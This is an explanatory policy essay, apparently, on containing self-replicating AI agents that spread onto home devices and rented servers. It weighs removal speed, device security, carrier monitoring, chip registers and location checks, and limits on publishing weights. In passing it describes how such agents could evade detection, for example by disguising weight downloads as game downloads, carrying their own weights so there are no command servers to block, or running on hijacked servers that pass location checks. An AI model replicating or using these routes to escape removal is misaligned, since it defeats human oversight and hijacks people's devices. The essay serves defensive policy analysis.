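Even instant removal doesn't stop the growth, because the copies on uncontrolled hardware keep producing more copies on such hardware, at a fifth of the original rate. The slower growth is still valuable, because in 30 days 100 copies would grow to 400 instead of about 100,000.

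Once providers remove copies within a day, reducing the share that escapes to uncontrolled hardware slows replication more than removing copies faster. Cutting removal time from one day to zero lengthens the doubling time by less than three days. With instant removal, halving the share that escapes lengthens the doubling time from 15 days to 30, and if only one copy in a hundred escaped, the doubling time would be 300 days.

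Copies on hardware that no provider controls don't have to be removed nearly as fast. If providers removed their copies instantly, the whole population would shrink as long as copies elsewhere lasted less than about 22 days on average. If providers took a day, the limit would be about 18 days. Good provider controls would therefore give device owners and the companies that connect homes and businesses to the internet weeks instead of days to remove copies. Even that may be too little time for home devices, because criminals had been exploiting the weakness behind Kimwolf for months before Krebs on Security described it.

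The model is too pessimistic in some ways, because copies on TV boxes would probably reproduce more slowly than copies on rented servers, and easy targets run out, as they did for Guan and colleagues' worm. But the share of one in five would not stay fixed. If providers removed copies quickly, most survivors would be agents that tended to use uncontrolled hardware, and their successors might use it more often.

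### Securing the devices

Better device security reduces the number of machines an agent can capture and the share of copies that escape. Much of the work is routine, such as requiring a login, closing access that only developers need and delivering updates. It would also protect people from human criminals, so governments could justify it even if AI never replicated autonomously.

A rule for new TV boxes doesn't affect the millions that people already own, and an unbranded manufacturer may never issue an update. Businesses have similar trouble with security cameras, door controls and heating systems. A specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* says companies often don't know which of these devices they have and seldom patch them.

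Patches may also have to come faster if agents can use a security advisory soon after its publication. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small sections and checking each request for access, so that one captured machine doesn't expose the rest. They also suggest using AI to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Saxe goes further in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, arguing that defenders should put AI agents throughout their networks because nobody can take the capability back from attackers.

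ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to enter but also to prepare for replicators that "are here to stay". Large companies can follow this advice more easily than households. A family whose TV box runs an agent at night may notice only that the box is a little slow.

### What internet carriers could do

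Internet carriers are the closest substitute for the missing provider, because they know who pays for each connection and can measure its traffic and disconnect it. According to Stanciuc, Zhou and Freeman suggest that carriers look for large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate, and quarantine customers whose devices are infected.

A 15 GB transfer from one household's TV box to another's would be unusual. An agent could avoid it by having each copy download its weights from a public website, which would look much like downloading a large game. Transfers between devices in the same home might never reach the carrier. The carrier would probably have a better chance of seeing the constant traffic between boxes that share one model across different homes, if it knew what to look for.

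Outsiders can't easily do this job for the carriers. Nokia Deepfield estimates that 100 to 200 million home devices are exploitable, most of them hidden from internet-wide scans because they share an address with other devices. The carrier can trace a shared address to the right customer, but it may not know which device in the home is responsible.

Operations against Kimwolf show what network-level action can do to an ordinary botnet. OffSeq's *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers* describes researchers blocking traffic to the servers that controlled the hijacked devices. QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports that XLab took over one of the botnet's control domains, but that the operators had begun using blockchain-based addresses, which are harder to take down. Unit 42 later found a new version with more resilient control servers.

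A replicator that carries its own model may have no command servers to block. Carriers would then have to find and quarantine infected homes one at a time, and they would face the same problem of false alarms as cloud providers. If a carrier with 20 million customers wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it could cut off 20,000 innocent households, some of which depend on the connection for work or emergency calls. The carrier could start by blocking only the suspicious device's traffic or by warning the customer.

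Carrier action and device security both fit the original strategy, because they apply where copies run and don't require anyone to judge how a developer trained a model. But carriers would be monitoring the general public, not only people who rent servers, so the loss of privacy would be much greater.

### Tracking chips and checking where they are

Governments could require sellers to record who buys AI chips, new or second-hand. This would help most with large models. Running a model with 744 billion parameters at home takes at least five 80 GB chips, which is an unusual purchase for a private person, so investigators could use the sales records to decide where to look.

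Records would help much less with a model of 30 billion parameters, because it fits on a gaming card that any electronics shop might sell, and nobody could usefully investigate every buyer. A register that started now would also miss many powerful chips, since the two kinds used in Guan and colleagues' experiments belong to classes that have shipped in the millions over four years. And if an agent hijacked a chip, even an accurate register would list only the chip's innocent owner.

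Location checks would show whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. In one design, a server at a known place sends the chip a request, the chip replies using a key that only it holds, and the server times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

Location checks under the Chip Security Act could expose chips smuggled to a hidden data centre, but a hijacked university server would pass because it would not have moved. Chips already sold may lack the feature, and nobody is likely to add it to TV boxes. A stronger version could make a chip stop working unless it regularly received permission. However, a government that could withhold permission would have power over every user of those chips, and so might an attacker who broke the system.

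Both measures shift enforcement from running copies to the supply of hardware. They don't require inspectors to decide what a training run is for, but they do require much of what governments would set up to supervise training, including registers of large chip owners and rules about where their chips may be. They are therefore only partly compatible with a strategy meant to leave developers alone.

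### Limiting who gets the weights

The most direct way to keep a capable model off uncontrolled hardware is not to publish its weights. Governments could require tests before release, delay publication while defenders prepare, or restrict who can download a model. Hosting websites could remove models that replicate themselves in tests. This would at least hinder a worm that downloads its weights again for each copy, but it would not affect one that carries the weights with it.

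None of this affects models that are already public. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that GLM-5.2 could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on agent tasks, while the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An American limit would not have applied to GLM-5.2's Chinese developer, and thousands of people may now have copies of the model.

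Limits on future models would have to cover smaller models each year. If small models match GLM-5.2 as soon as Zhou and Freeman expect, a rule for the largest models would miss the ones best suited to home devices. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are popular with researchers and small businesses because they run on cheap hardware, so restricting them would hurt both groups. It would also take these models away from defenders, who in Saxe's view need them most.

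This measure brings back the upstream control that the strategy was meant to avoid, because somebody has to decide before release whether a model is too good at replicating. That puts the burden on developers again, much as the Beijing scientists wanted. Testing finished models would avoid the question of intent, but a pass would soon be out of date. Guan and colleagues cite research in which better prompts and further training improved a model of 32 billion parameters by more than 40%, using eight hours on a single H100. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can buy that much computing for $40, at $5 an hour.
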